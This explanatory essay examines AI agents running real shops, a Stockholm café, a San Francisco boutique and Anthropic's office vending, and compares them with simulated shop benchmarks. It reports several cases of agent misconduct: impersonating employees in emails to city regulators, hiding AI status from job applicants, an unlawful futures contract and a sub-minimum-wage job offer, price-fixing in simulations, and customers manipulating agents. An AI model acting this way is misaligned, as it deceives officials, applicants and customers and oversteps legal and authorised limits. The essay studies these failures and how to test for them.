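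Andon Labs' 2025 report has no such rate either, and its monitoring was not designed to produce one. Other language models monitored the agents for misconduct, but to save money the firm gave them only a short stretch of messages at a time. The firm says they often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. A message such as "your order shipped on Tuesday" looks harmless unless the monitoring model can also see the order. The firm periodically gave a reasoning model much longer stretches of the history, which would catch more.

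To estimate how often an agent makes false statements, testers could compare a random sample of its statements about orders, payments and its own tools with the shop's records. For each false statement, they would then check what was in the context window when the agent made it. If the correct information was missing, the agent had lost it or never had it. If the information was there, the agent may have lied or overlooked it, and only its reasoning could help show which.

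## What goes wrong with physical goods, the law and employees?

An agent can also make mistakes because its records never included a fact it needs. In the first week of stocking the Stockholm café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The story comes from Andon Labs' own post about the café, which Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes on his blog.

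A human manager would have seen the kitchen before ordering food for it. Mona has emails, web pages, sales figures and messages from staff, and it's quite possible for none of these to mention a stove. Other mistakes at the café have a similar cause:

- Mona arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. Nextgov/FCW reports that the driver had no key, no door code and no way to leave the boxes.
- The sign outside is easy to miss. Business Today describes a visitor who walked past the entrance twice and later emailed Mona about it. The agent works in 30-minute cycles, and he got no answer while he was there.
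- Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the baristas, wanted a proper fridge for sandwiches, but Mona bought a cheaper cold plate. He then had to explain that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead.

People on site supplied the missing facts, usually after the agent had acted. Mona could have learned some of them earlier by asking the baristas on Slack, for example, whether the café could cook eggs. In Project Vend, Anthropic got good results by making its agent research prices before quoting them. A café could also require its agent to ask staff about storage and cooking before it orders anything new.

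### Tomatoes, napkins and candles

Missing facts about the building don't explain every bad order. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes keep longer but make a sandwich soggy, which a language model should be able to work out without seeing the café. Mona seems to have solved the spoilage problem without considering how the tomatoes would be used.

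The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Grzelczak called it a "wall of shame", and it held 15 kg of canned tomatoes and 10 litres of cooking oil that he could not use in anything on the menu. Andon Labs' list adds 9 litres of coconut milk, 3,000 nitrile gloves and 6,000 napkins. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, an Associated Press story, also mentions four first-aid kits.

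Mona's order of 6,000 napkins may not have been so bad at the time. The café was serving 50 to 80 customers a day in its opening weeks, so at one napkin each, the order would have lasted 75 to 120 days. At the rate Tuutti reported in November, fewer than ten purchases on most days, the napkins would last most of two years, though unlike eggs they don't spoil.

Andon Labs blames the limited context window, according to an Associated Press report relayed by BNT, Bulgaria's public broadcaster. This explains repeated orders well but the eggs poorly, since there was no earlier order to forget.

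The San Francisco boutique had the same trouble with candles. Bzh, summarising Bloomberg, reports that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle, while Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) describes repeated over-ordering. An agent that stocks too many scents has misjudged its customers. Repeated over-ordering may instead mean that the agent has lost track of its stock, and an accurate count would help with that. In Vending-Bench, the agent can get a count by asking its sub-agent, but in a real shop somebody has to count the candles and enter the number.

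Even a perfect stock count would not prevent some errors about stock. Luna told an NBC reporter why it had chosen a particular brand of tea for the boutique, although the boutique does not sell tea. Moneywise reports that Luna sent an email minutes after the interview saying, "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." The quick correction suggests that Luna could have got the right answer from its records during the interview.

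At the café, GPT-5.5 tracked stock more closely than Gemini had. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW's columnist that Mona now checked how much they had of everything, down to the box. But when the columnist visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable. Mona may have failed to order, or it may have been saving money, because the screen on the wall showed only 18,486 kronor left, roughly $1,700. One visit can't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that closer counting is not enough to keep a café stocked.

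Correcting a bad order also takes up suppliers' time. Andon Labs says that Mona often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Willison objects that the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment.

### An onion contract and a $10 security guard

Anthropic describes two occasions in the second phase of Project Vend when its agents were ready to do something unlawful and an employee had to stop them. This happened even though laws are published and an agent can learn them without visiting the premises.

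The first began when an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour Cash, the chief-executive agent, called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and then the two sides would settle the difference in cash:

- If onions cost $0.80 a pound in January, the shop would pay the engineer 15 cents a pound, or $60.
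- If they cost $0.50, the engineer would pay the shop $60.

The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without handling any. Seymour's terms included no fee for taking that risk, so the contract was poor business even apart from the law.

Neither agent had raised the question of legality before another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US statute of 1958 that Anthropic says bans contracts of this kind. Seymour then cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach". The act refers to trading on organised exchanges, so a lawyer might dispute whether it covers a private contract between an engineer and a vending shop.

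The other case began when an employee reported that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then asked that employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that $10 was well below California's minimum wage, which was $16.50 in 2025. Claudius backed down, adding that the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway.

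That approval might not have been much protection, since Seymour had just endorsed the onion contract.

Claudius could search the web, and minimum wages are easy to look up, so it most likely erred because it did not treat either request as a legal matter. Anthropic had added checks on prices and delivery times for new products. Adding a legal check to that list might have caught the onion request. It would probably have missed the wage offer, because that followed a report of theft, not a product request, and so would not have triggered the checks.

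In both cases, someone other than the person dealing with the agent objected. That worked at Anthropic, where colleagues could see what was happening and one of them had heard of an obscure law about onions. When a customer emails a shop privately, nobody else sees the exchange and can object.

### Permits in Stockholm

The café is the better test of how an agent deals with officials, because Andon Labs obtained the boutique's permits itself. Mona got the café's permits for food handling and outdoor seating, but some of the paperwork was flawed.

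Mona applied for the outdoor seating through an online police service that did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to log in to official websites. An AI agent can't hold a BankID in its own right. The application needed a drawing of the site. Mona had never seen the street but generated a sketch anyway, and the police sent it back for revision. This was the same problem as with the eggs, but this time a police officer had to point out the mistake.

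More seriously, PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official may reasonably assume that the person named as the sender has read the message and stands behind it. If it contained an error, the employee might have to answer for a statement they never made. Mona may have used their names because official forms usually expect a human applicant, but that is a guess.

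The café also drew the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities, and Petersson told Fortune that it passed their inspection. This is the company's own account, and a pass on working conditions is not evidence about the emails to the city or proof that Mona followed every workplace norm. The Associated Press describes Mona's habit of messaging baristas outside working hours as "a workplace no-no in Sweden".

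### Did applicants know who was hiring them?

Luna's job advertisements on Indeed did not mention that it was an AI. The only stated reason comes from nnewstech (2026), a small technology blog, which says Luna left this out so that the advertisements would not be flagged as a scam. The explanation is plausible, but the blog is not a strong source. It also says that Luna handles payroll and legal compliance, but Bzh, citing Bloomberg, says Andon Labs' staff deal with personnel matters.

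Luna did not always tell candidates during interviews that it was an AI, either. Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin*, a Romanian report based on Andon Labs' launch post, says that the two people Luna hired knew from the start of the conversation that their boss would be an AI. Both accounts can be true if Luna told the successful candidates but not some of the others.

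The first line of Mona's advertisement in Stockholm said that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates and some from the technology industry. Grzelczak thought the advertisement was a joke, partly because it had appeared on 1 April, according to Newsbeast, a Greek site relaying Agence France-Presse. He applied anyway. Disclosing that an AI is hiring may put some people off, but an advertisement that does so can still find a barista. It is unclear whether this one would have passed Indeed's fraud checks in San Francisco.

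Mona sensibly passed over the applicants with doctorates and hired Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, after a 30-minute interview. Luna's record is more mixed. Resident reports that it once pursued a candidate in Afghanistan, although the business needs its staff to work in person on Union Street in San Francisco. A human recruiter would hardly think to list being in San Francisco as a requirement, because it is too obvious.

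Pay may also have been a problem. SFist, the local news site that Barmann writes for, ran an April headline saying that Luna was paying female employees less. Luna had hired only two full-time workers by then, at $22 to $24 an hour, so any gap was at most about $2 an hour, and a difference in experience could explain it. California law requires employers to have such a reason if they pay men and women differently for similar work.

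### What is it like to work for one?

Grzelczak worked at the café under both models, which makes him the best source on it. While Gemini was in charge, he told Dagens PS (*Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*) that Mona was a surprisingly good boss. It communicated well, and he was free to speak his mind and add his own items to the menu. He found the job much nicer than his previous café jobs. But Mona also sent messages late at night and did not always handle leave properly.

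With GPT-5.5, Mona became more demanding. It still tended to side with the staff on small things, but it asked more questions about their work, such as whether anyone had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a table. It also booked an event for 150 people without telling the baristas, who would have had to serve them.

Luna also made mistakes with schedules. At first it scheduled too few people for the busy weekend period, and it changed the plan after discussing it with the team. As with the eggs, the correction came from the people affected by the mistake.

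Luna can see part of its shop through the security cameras, which gives it facts that Mona lacked, but it doesn't always interpret them well. Moneywise reports that Luna saw an employee using a smartphone during a slow period and updated the staff handbook in response. If there were no customers, the phone use may not have harmed the shop. Luna also sends employees their instructions over Slack, so the person could have been reading one of those messages, which a camera image would not show.

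### The dismissal of August 2026

In mid-August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, and added that this was the first time, as far as it knew, that an AI boss had fired a human. "Fired" overstates what Luna did. The sequence below combines Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, with the accounts of Barmann and Pirate Wires (2026):

1. In the spring, Luna wrote a staff handbook with an attendance policy.
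2. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, or about three in every four. This sometimes left the shop closed for hours.
3. Luna gave increasingly serious warnings and arranged extra training. It went on like this for months, having lost track of its own policy.
4. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.
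5. Andon Labs stepped in. It asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules, and then to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
6. Luna recommended parting ways. It also advised that a person should break the news in a conversation.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs says Luna was then a little too quick to find a replacement. Luna recommended a candidate who was possibly under-qualified and had missed the first interview, even though the employee being replaced was always late.

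Andon Labs writes that Luna "needed a nudge" to reach its decision, and Barmann thinks it was led to the answer. The company's question was leading, because owners who ask an agent to look up the attendance rules and reconsider a worker who has broken them are suggesting the answer they expect. These agents also tend to agree with whoever is writing to them. But 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is a bad record, so a neutral question might have led to the same recommendation. Andon Labs could test this by giving copies of the model the same records and asking for a routine review of all the staff, without mentioning lateness. If most copies still recommended dismissal, the nudge mattered mainly as a reminder.

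The months before the nudge are more informative because nobody was prompting Luna then. Petersson says a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner. A colleague of the dismissed worker told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and called Luna, his manager, "a damn near non-entity". He also found his former co-worker unreliable and was not upset by the dismissal. He still works for Andon Labs, which may affect what he says to reporters, but his description of the company's AI is unflattering.

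The missing handbook can explain only part of this leniency. Luna had detected the lateness, since it kept issuing warnings, and a manager doesn't need a written policy to know that a shop can't make sales while it's locked. In the chat, an employee who apologises for being late is also much like the friendly customers who talked Claudius into discounts. And when Luna did say no, as with the snacks, it couldn't enforce its decision through Slack.

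Petersson expects the opposite problem in future. He told Inc. magazine that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live with managers like that. We can't tell whether he is right from one case in which a 2026 model was very slow to dismiss someone.

### Why sales records can't justify opening hours

The boutique's accounts would not show the sales it lost on the mornings it opened late. Those hours would appear as hours without sales, just as they would if the shop had been open and no customers had come.

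Mona made a mistake of this kind about the café's opening hours. When GPT-5.5 was running the café, the agent defended the existing hours by saying there were no sales outside them, even though the café was shut at those times and could not have sold anything.

The made-up figures below show why the argument fails. They describe a café that opens at nine, first on a street full of early commuters and then on a quiet one.

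| Hour | Café | People who would buy, commuter street | People who would buy, quiet street | Sales recorded on either street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Closed | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 8–9 | Closed | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9–10 | Open | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10–11 | Open | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent can see only the last column, which is the same for both streets. More months of the same records would not help, however carefully the agent studied them.

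The café could test earlier opening by starting at seven on two random weekdays each week for a couple of months. Suppose each customer brings in 30 kronor after ingredient costs and a barista costs 200 kronor an hour, so the two extra hours cost 400. On the commuter street, 15 early customers would bring in 450 kronor, a gain of 50 a day, while the single customer on the quiet street would bring in 30, a loss of 370.

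Counting only the early sales could still mislead. If three of the 15 commuters would otherwise have come after nine, the café has gained only 12 customers, who bring in 360 kronor, and the longer hours lose 40 kronor a day. The agent should compare sales for the whole day on trial days and ordinary days. It should also put up a sign and allow a week or two for people to notice it, especially if the café's entrance is easy to walk past.

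There is a cheaper first step, which is to ask the baristas whether anyone tries the door while they are setting up.

The same gap in the records appears whenever a product runs out. A machine stocked with six cans of cola will record at most six sales, even if ten people wanted one. Mona asked why a table at the café had not ordered cinnamon buns. When Nextgov/FCW's columnist tried to order one in June, Grzelczak told her that Mona hadn't bought any.

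## Which failures do simulations miss, and why?

The eggs, the onion contract and the late employee all come from real shops, but that alone doesn't show that a simulation would have missed them. Perhaps nobody looked. It makes sense to call a failure "deployment-only" if it meets three conditions:

1. It happened in a real shop.
2. No published simulation with a comparable model shows it.
3. The simulations lack whatever produced it, such as a kitchen or a haggling customer.

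These conditions rule out some of the best-known stories. Claudius and Seymour Cash talked all night about transcendence, but Claude models had already drifted the same way in Anthropic's tests. No known simulation has produced anything like the day Claudius claimed to be a man in a blazer, but nobody knows what caused that episode, so the cause may also be present in simulations.

The table sorts the main failures, based on what testers have published. Some entries could change because Andon Labs publishes only extracts from its logs.

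| Failure | Where it has appeared | What the other setting lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a delay as a catastrophe | Both | |
| Repeated over-ordering | Both | |
| Correcting a mistake, then repeating it | Both | |
| Agents drifting into spiritual talk | Both | |
| Ruinous discounts and store credit | Real shops only | Customers who bargain |
| Losing track of dozens of requests at once | Real shops only | Customers who all write at the same time |
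| Belief in false identities and a rigged vote | Real shops only | People who lie about who they are |
| An unlawful contract and wage offer | Real shops only | Laws |
| Eggs without a stove, a delivery with nobody there | Real shops only | A building |
| Months of leniency over lateness | Real shops only | Employees |
| Opening hours justified by sales in those hours | Real shops only, but a borderline case | Closing times |
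| Price cartels | Simulation only, so far | Rival shops run by agents |
| Large payments to fraudulent suppliers | Simulation only, so far | Agents that can spend large sums without approval |
| Invented quotes from rival suppliers | Simulation only, so far | Nothing obvious |

Some failures may seem absent from real shops only because they are harder to detect there. The invented quote in the last row is a possible example. Luna haggles with real suppliers, so it has had the opportunity to invent one. It may never have done so, but a false quote in an email looks the same as a true one, and someone would have to phone the rival wholesaler to catch it. In a simulation, Andon Labs can check a quote by searching every message the suppliers sent.

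### Could a better simulator include them?

Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs started Project Vend with almost the exact code from Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts, such as the sales. Petersson says this took about three days. The shared code makes the two unusually easy to compare, because one of the biggest changes was replacing the demand formula with real people.

The founders expected the agent to pick snacks, study which ones sold and try a few new ones. They hadn't designed it to take orders, but people ordered things anyway, mostly odd speciality items, and most of what the founders learned came from those requests. "Humans are just out of distribution," Backlund says, meaning that they fall outside the cases the simulation had prepared anyone for.

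A simulator could now include special orders and hagglers, but it would be harder to include tricks that no one has thought of yet. Anthropic reports that some employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and others persuaded Claudius to end every message with an emoji of their choice. In a shared Slack channel, one customer's successful trick can also give other customers ideas. Letting simulated customers read each other's chats could reproduce this copying, but it wouldn't supply the original trick.

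Serving many customers at once is easier to simulate. Vending-Bench's clock pauses until the agent acts, while real customers keep sending messages. Claudius, running as a single agent, had perhaps ten Slack conversations open at once and had to keep switching between orders, so Andon Labs eventually split it into parallel branches that shared some memory. A simulator whose clock kept running would expose the same problem.

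Uncertain identity is also easy to simulate. Two simulated customers with the same display name would be enough to test the MacBook trick, and false claims of authority are such an old kind of fraud that a designer should think of them. It would be harder to design a test that anticipates the 164,000 votes from Apple employees.

A simulator could fine an agent for paying less than the minimum wage. Petersson suggests tax fraud as a model for such a test, since a business that commits it keeps more money if it is not caught. But a designer has to choose which laws to include, and hardly anyone would have chosen the Onion Futures Act. A lawyer who read a random sample of the agent's contracts could check for violations of more laws, but only if a simulated customer had first asked for something as unusual as an onion future.

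The physical world is harder to simulate because simulated worlds are usually too strict. In one *AutoVend* run, Kimi K3 tried to send out 49 lots of goods that the warehouse didn't have enough of. The software rejected all 49, so the agent found out immediately. A real wholesaler will deliver the eggs an agent orders without checking whether the café has a stove. To reproduce that mistake, the builder of a simulator would have to model a kitchen without a stove and not tell the agent, which they would only think to do if they already knew about the failure.

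Staff in simulated shops are unrealistically reliable. In *AutoVend*, someone is available to visit the machines every working day, and nobody oversleeps. A developer could easily script an employee who arrives late for three shifts in four, but the agent's leniency may depend on how the employee apologises, and a language model playing the employee might apologise quite differently from a person.

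The argument about opening hours is a borderline case because simulations already contain most of what caused it. An agent in *AutoVend* sees only the sales that its own products, prices and stock made possible, and the software hides unmet demand. The researchers also had to avoid mistaking sales for demand when they built the simulator. A factory machine might sell mostly drinks because factory workers want drinks, or because its operator stocked little else. So they compared what each type of site sold with what they would expect from the products on its shelves.

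Andon Labs found GPT-5.5's error at the café by asking it to justify its hours. A tester could check for the same mistake in a simulation by asking the agent why it doesn't stock a product it has never tried to sell. The agent has made the mistake if it answers that the product has no sales.

### Do simulated customers behave like people?

Having a language model play the customers is a natural way to add bargaining to a simulated shop, but researchers have only recently begun to check how well this works. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger studies followed in 2026.

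Both use τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, following a written brief, and the software checks whether the company's database ends up as it should. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the customer on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

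With people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. With most of the general-purpose models it did better, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". Their figures for GPT-4o in the role of customer show some of the reasons:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
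| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers score similarity on each measure by doubling the smaller figure, dividing by the sum of both figures and multiplying by 100. The politeness figures, 15.3 and 49.0, give a score of about 48. A combined index includes scores like this along with others for task outcomes and customer ratings. The best simulator reached 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people, compared with one another, averaged 92.7.

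Simulated customers also tend to give all their details at the start. A person might write only that they need help with a return, whereas a model supplies the name, email address and order number at once. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

Better instructions may not fix this easily. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, some of its behavior became more human-like, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial of only 50 tasks. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people lowered the agent's success rate below the human figure, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models couldn't follow the brief.

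*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers can overstate or understate how well an agent does with real people. The researchers picked 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer with the same agent.

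The agent succeeded with American participants 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, which was set by design across the six levels. The average error at individual levels was much larger, at 15.1 percentage points, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the overall average. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was zero, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

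Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably luck. The researchers labelled tasks as hard based on five attempts, and an agent that can complete a task one time in five will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This kind of luck explains the drop from 60% to 39% less well.

In the same study, the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending only on which model played the customer. The simulation was also more accurate for some customers than for others. Its average error was 11.7 points for white Americans who speak standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

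The studies don't cover the behaviour that cost the office shops most, because their participants played a part with a goal written for them and had nothing to gain from cheating an imaginary airline. Ben came up with the idea of asking for 1,000 credits himself, and stood to gain $49,000 worth of goods. The gap between simulated and real customers could well be wider in a shop than in τ-bench, though nobody has measured it. The studies' conversations were also short, whereas a shopkeeper has to remember its promises for months.

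### Do simulated scores predict real results?

No published study appears to have ranked a set of models in a simulated shop and then in matching real ones. Andon Labs had close to the right set-up in August 2025, when six models were running seven office machines, but it reported only their combined sales, and each machine served different customers.

Such a comparison would need more than a couple of models. A meaningless score would put three models in the right order by chance one time in six, but five models only one time in 120. Each real shop would also have to run long enough that one good week couldn't decide the result.

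*AutoVend* comes closest to checking a simulator against reality, but it checks only the simulated customers, not the agents. Its error of 47% for one machine in one week is high, but repeating each machine's average from the previous four weeks gave an error of 56%, so the simulator does capture something about real customers. However, the simulated customers' response to price is an assumption that could change which agent looks good.

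Suppose a drink costs the shop 6.50 yuan and sells for 10, and an agent raises the price to 11. *AutoVend*'s price elasticities range from 2.4 to 3.5, so take 3, and ignore the rest of the formula:

- At the old price, 100 sales bring in a gross profit of 350 yuan.
- At the new price, sales fall to about 75 (100 × 1.1⁻³). Each now earns 4.50, for a total of about 338 yuan, so the increase was a mistake.
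- If the true elasticity were 1.5, the shop would still sell about 87 drinks and make about 390 yuan. The same increase would have been a good decision.

An agent that charges high prices could therefore do badly in the simulation and well in a real lunchroom, or the other way round.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing many agents in simulation, then repeating a selection of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. This would be cheaper than repeating every test. For shops, it might mean giving the top five agents in the simulation a few weeks each of real customer requests, with a person checking every purchase.

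They also found that τ-bench's automatic score often differs from customers' judgments. People rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures. Customers' judgments can be wrong too, since someone who talks an agent into a forbidden refund will presumably be satisfied. But a shop that earns a good profit in simulation may soon lose real customers if it annoys them.

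### Why did Claude Opus 4.8 score below Opus 4.7?

Andon Labs expected Opus 4.8 to beat its predecessor on Vending-Bench 2. When it did much worse, the firm first suspected a fault in the benchmark. Petersson later found an explanation in Anthropic's safety documentation for the model. Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to teach business skills.

The part that Anthropic left out also covered robustness against adversarial agents. The company dropped it after finding that this part had contributed to dishonesty. The omission is consistent with both the losses to fraudsters and the better conduct. Anthropic's launch announcement for the model also reports "substantially lower" rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, than for Opus 4.7.

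If Petersson is right, some of Opus 4.7's high score came from training for this kind of task rather than from general ability. He says the benchmark's purpose lately has been to find out whether models that developers have trained hard on long programming tasks can carry that ability over to something unfamiliar, like running a business. It would be less useful for that if a model had already been trained on business tasks.

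There are other possible explanations. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 lost older information at maximum effort, but this can't account for everything, because at the lower setting the model used about as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 normally does and still scored lower. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, the successor to a test of how well models understand physical rooms. Lessons in business seem unlikely to help with that, so the model may have had a broader weakness.

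Anthropic could settle the question by training two copies of a model, one with the business component and one without, and having Andon Labs test both. Outsiders could at least run Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on *AutoVend*, which has no suppliers to negotiate with. If 4.8 did as well as 4.7 there, the missing training in bargaining and resisting fraud would be a more convincing explanation.

A score that reflects training can still be a good predictor if the training carries over to real shops. People who have taken a bookkeeping course usually keep better books. A habit of refusing to pay $9,000 for a supplier's "membership" should be useful anywhere, but skill at bargaining with simulated wholesalers may be useless with real ones.

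Luna may have run on Opus 4.8 for a time, but no shop has tried both versions under similar conditions, so the real trials don't yet show which model is the better shopkeeper.

### What simulations found first

Defenders of simulation can reply that the list of failures seen only in real deployments keeps getting shorter. Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2 as building on lessons from real deployments, and the benchmark's dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds are examples. Once a failure has happened in a real shop, a programmer can add it to the next version and test every new model on it many times. No technical barrier prevents a third version from including hagglers, duplicate names and a barista who oversleeps.

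Simulations have also revealed some failures before real shops did. In February 2026, two months before Andon Market opened, Futurism reported that Claude had fixed prices in a simulation. The same agent sold KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock. No real trial could have shown this, because no two AI-run shops have yet competed on the same street. A real cartel would also have cost customers money before anyone learned from it.

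Petersson says Andon Labs didn't design the benchmark to produce misconduct, "but it happened anyway". The agents had email, web search and a reason to make money, and they came up with price-fixing themselves. So a simulation can reveal unexpected behaviour, but it is much worse at producing unexpected situations, because either the designer or a fairly compliant language model has to write them. Petersson says that mimicking real customers is "pretty much impossible", and Anthropic gives the variety of unexpected situations as part of its reason for running a real shop.

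Trials with real customers shorten the list of failures that simulations miss, but mainly for the kinds of shop already tried. Years of running office fridges would not have taught anyone to check whether a café had a stove, or to ask who would sign the emails to the city. A simulated café could now include both problems, but the designer of the first simulated pharmacy would again have to guess which problems to include.

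## How much can one real shop prove?

A trial in a real pharmacy might reveal problems that no designer would think to simulate, but it would still cover only one pharmacy. Most of what testers have learned from AI-run businesses comes from single incidents. For example, Andon Labs also has language models running radio stations, and Petersson describes how Gemini played a song strongly associated with Nazi marches in the Second World War when a listener to its station requested it.

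This one case proves that Gemini can fail in this way, at least with that station's instructions and history. But it doesn't show how often Gemini would do it, because a model can answer the same request differently each time, or what another model would have done. The cause is also uncertain, since Gemini may have missed the song's history or may have recognised it and played the song anyway. Petersson calls this the "N equals one problem", where N is the number of cases.

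### Did GPT-5.5 run the café better than Gemini?

At first sight the Stockholm café offers a fair comparison, because two models ran the same business. Petersson thought that GPT-5.5 was doing better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but he added that the situation was so messy that it was "very hard to tell". Much more than the model had changed:

- Newspapers wrote about the opening, so Gemini had to order for crowds that were hard to predict. GPT-5.5 took over a calmer café.
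- Gemini started in April, and GPT-5.5 was in charge by June. The café has outdoor seating, so better weather alone could have raised sales.
- GPT-5.5 inherited experienced baristas, supplier accounts and a record of what had sold. Gemini had to start without any of these.
- Andon Labs replaced Gemini after a bad spell, partly because of the 99% discount. A business tends to do a little better after its worst weeks whoever is in charge, since some of the bad luck doesn't repeat.

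Leftover stock can also distort the comparison. Suppose Gemini's 6,000 napkins cost 1,200 kronor (a made-up price) and customers used 2,000 of them before GPT-5.5 took over. If the accounts record a purchase on the day the café pays, Gemini is charged the full 1,200 kronor and GPT-5.5 gets 4,000 napkins free. Dividing the cost by use would charge 400 kronor to Gemini and 800 to GPT-5.5.

Customer numbers would favour Gemini instead, because the café was much busier in its opening weeks than in November, when Tuutti wrote about it. It would be unfair to blame GPT-5.5 for the whole fall in customers, for the same reasons it would be unfair to credit it with the whole improvement in profit.

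Republic World reports that the café is billed as a "controlled experiment". That is accurate only in the everyday sense that people keep an eye on it. To isolate the model, Andon Labs could have switched back and forth:

1. Divide 24 weeks into six pairs of fortnights.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide which model runs the café first.
3. Keep the instructions and tools the same throughout.
4. Count the stock at every change, and charge each model for what it used.
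5. Compare the two profits within each pair.

If the models were equally good, GPT-5.5 would win all six pairs only one time in 64 (0.5⁶). The actual change amounts to a single pair without a coin toss, and an equally good model would win a single pair half the time by luck.

One weakness of switching models every fortnight is that the effects of one model's decisions carry over into the other's turn. A customer annoyed by Gemini may stay away while GPT-5.5 is in charge. Andon Labs could avoid this by opening a dozen cafés and assigning a model to each at random, but it would have to pay rent on all of them.

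### What does a clean record show?

It is tempting to treat a long period without a failure as proof that an agent is safe. The calculation is simple if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. If an agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

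p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above this bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Andon Labs later replayed the radio request 25 times per model, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Both did much better than Gemini, but 25 refusals cannot rule out a failure rate of 11%. At that rate, a station that received the request once a week would play the song about six times a year. The result also applies only to this request, made to a station with this history.

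The formula requires a count of the occasions when the agent could have failed. Andon Labs reports that none of its office agents tried to collect sensitive information from customers or refused maintenance. If the firm had interrupted agents for maintenance ten times, the upper bound on the refusal rate would be 26%. Andon Labs doesn't give the number of interruptions, so readers can't calculate a bound from the report. Any undetected failure would also be counted as a trial without a failure.

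Weeks in one shop are a poor substitute for independent trials because the agent has the same model, instructions and customers each week and rereads notes from earlier weeks. Luna dealt with 17 late arrivals, but they all involved the same employee, and Luna's earlier warnings were already part of the history when it wrote the later ones. Counting these late arrivals as 17 separate tests of how Luna handles lateness would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

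Suppose, as an extreme case, that three shops in ten have a fault in their instructions that makes the agent fail every week, while the other seven never fail. The average failure rate is 30%. A tester who picks one of these shops at random and watches it for 25 weeks has a 70% chance of seeing no failures, because each later week repeats the result of the first and adds no information. If every shop instead had an independent 30% chance of failing each week, 25 clean weeks in a row would happen only about once in 7,500 attempts.

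Real shops are presumably somewhere in between. A common rough correction divides the number of weeks, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r measures how alike weeks in the same shop are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.2, 25 weeks count as about 4.3 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 11% to about 50%. Nobody has measured r for an AI-run shop. Watching 25 shops for a week each would avoid much of this problem but would miss failures that take months to develop.

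### Customers who come to see the AI

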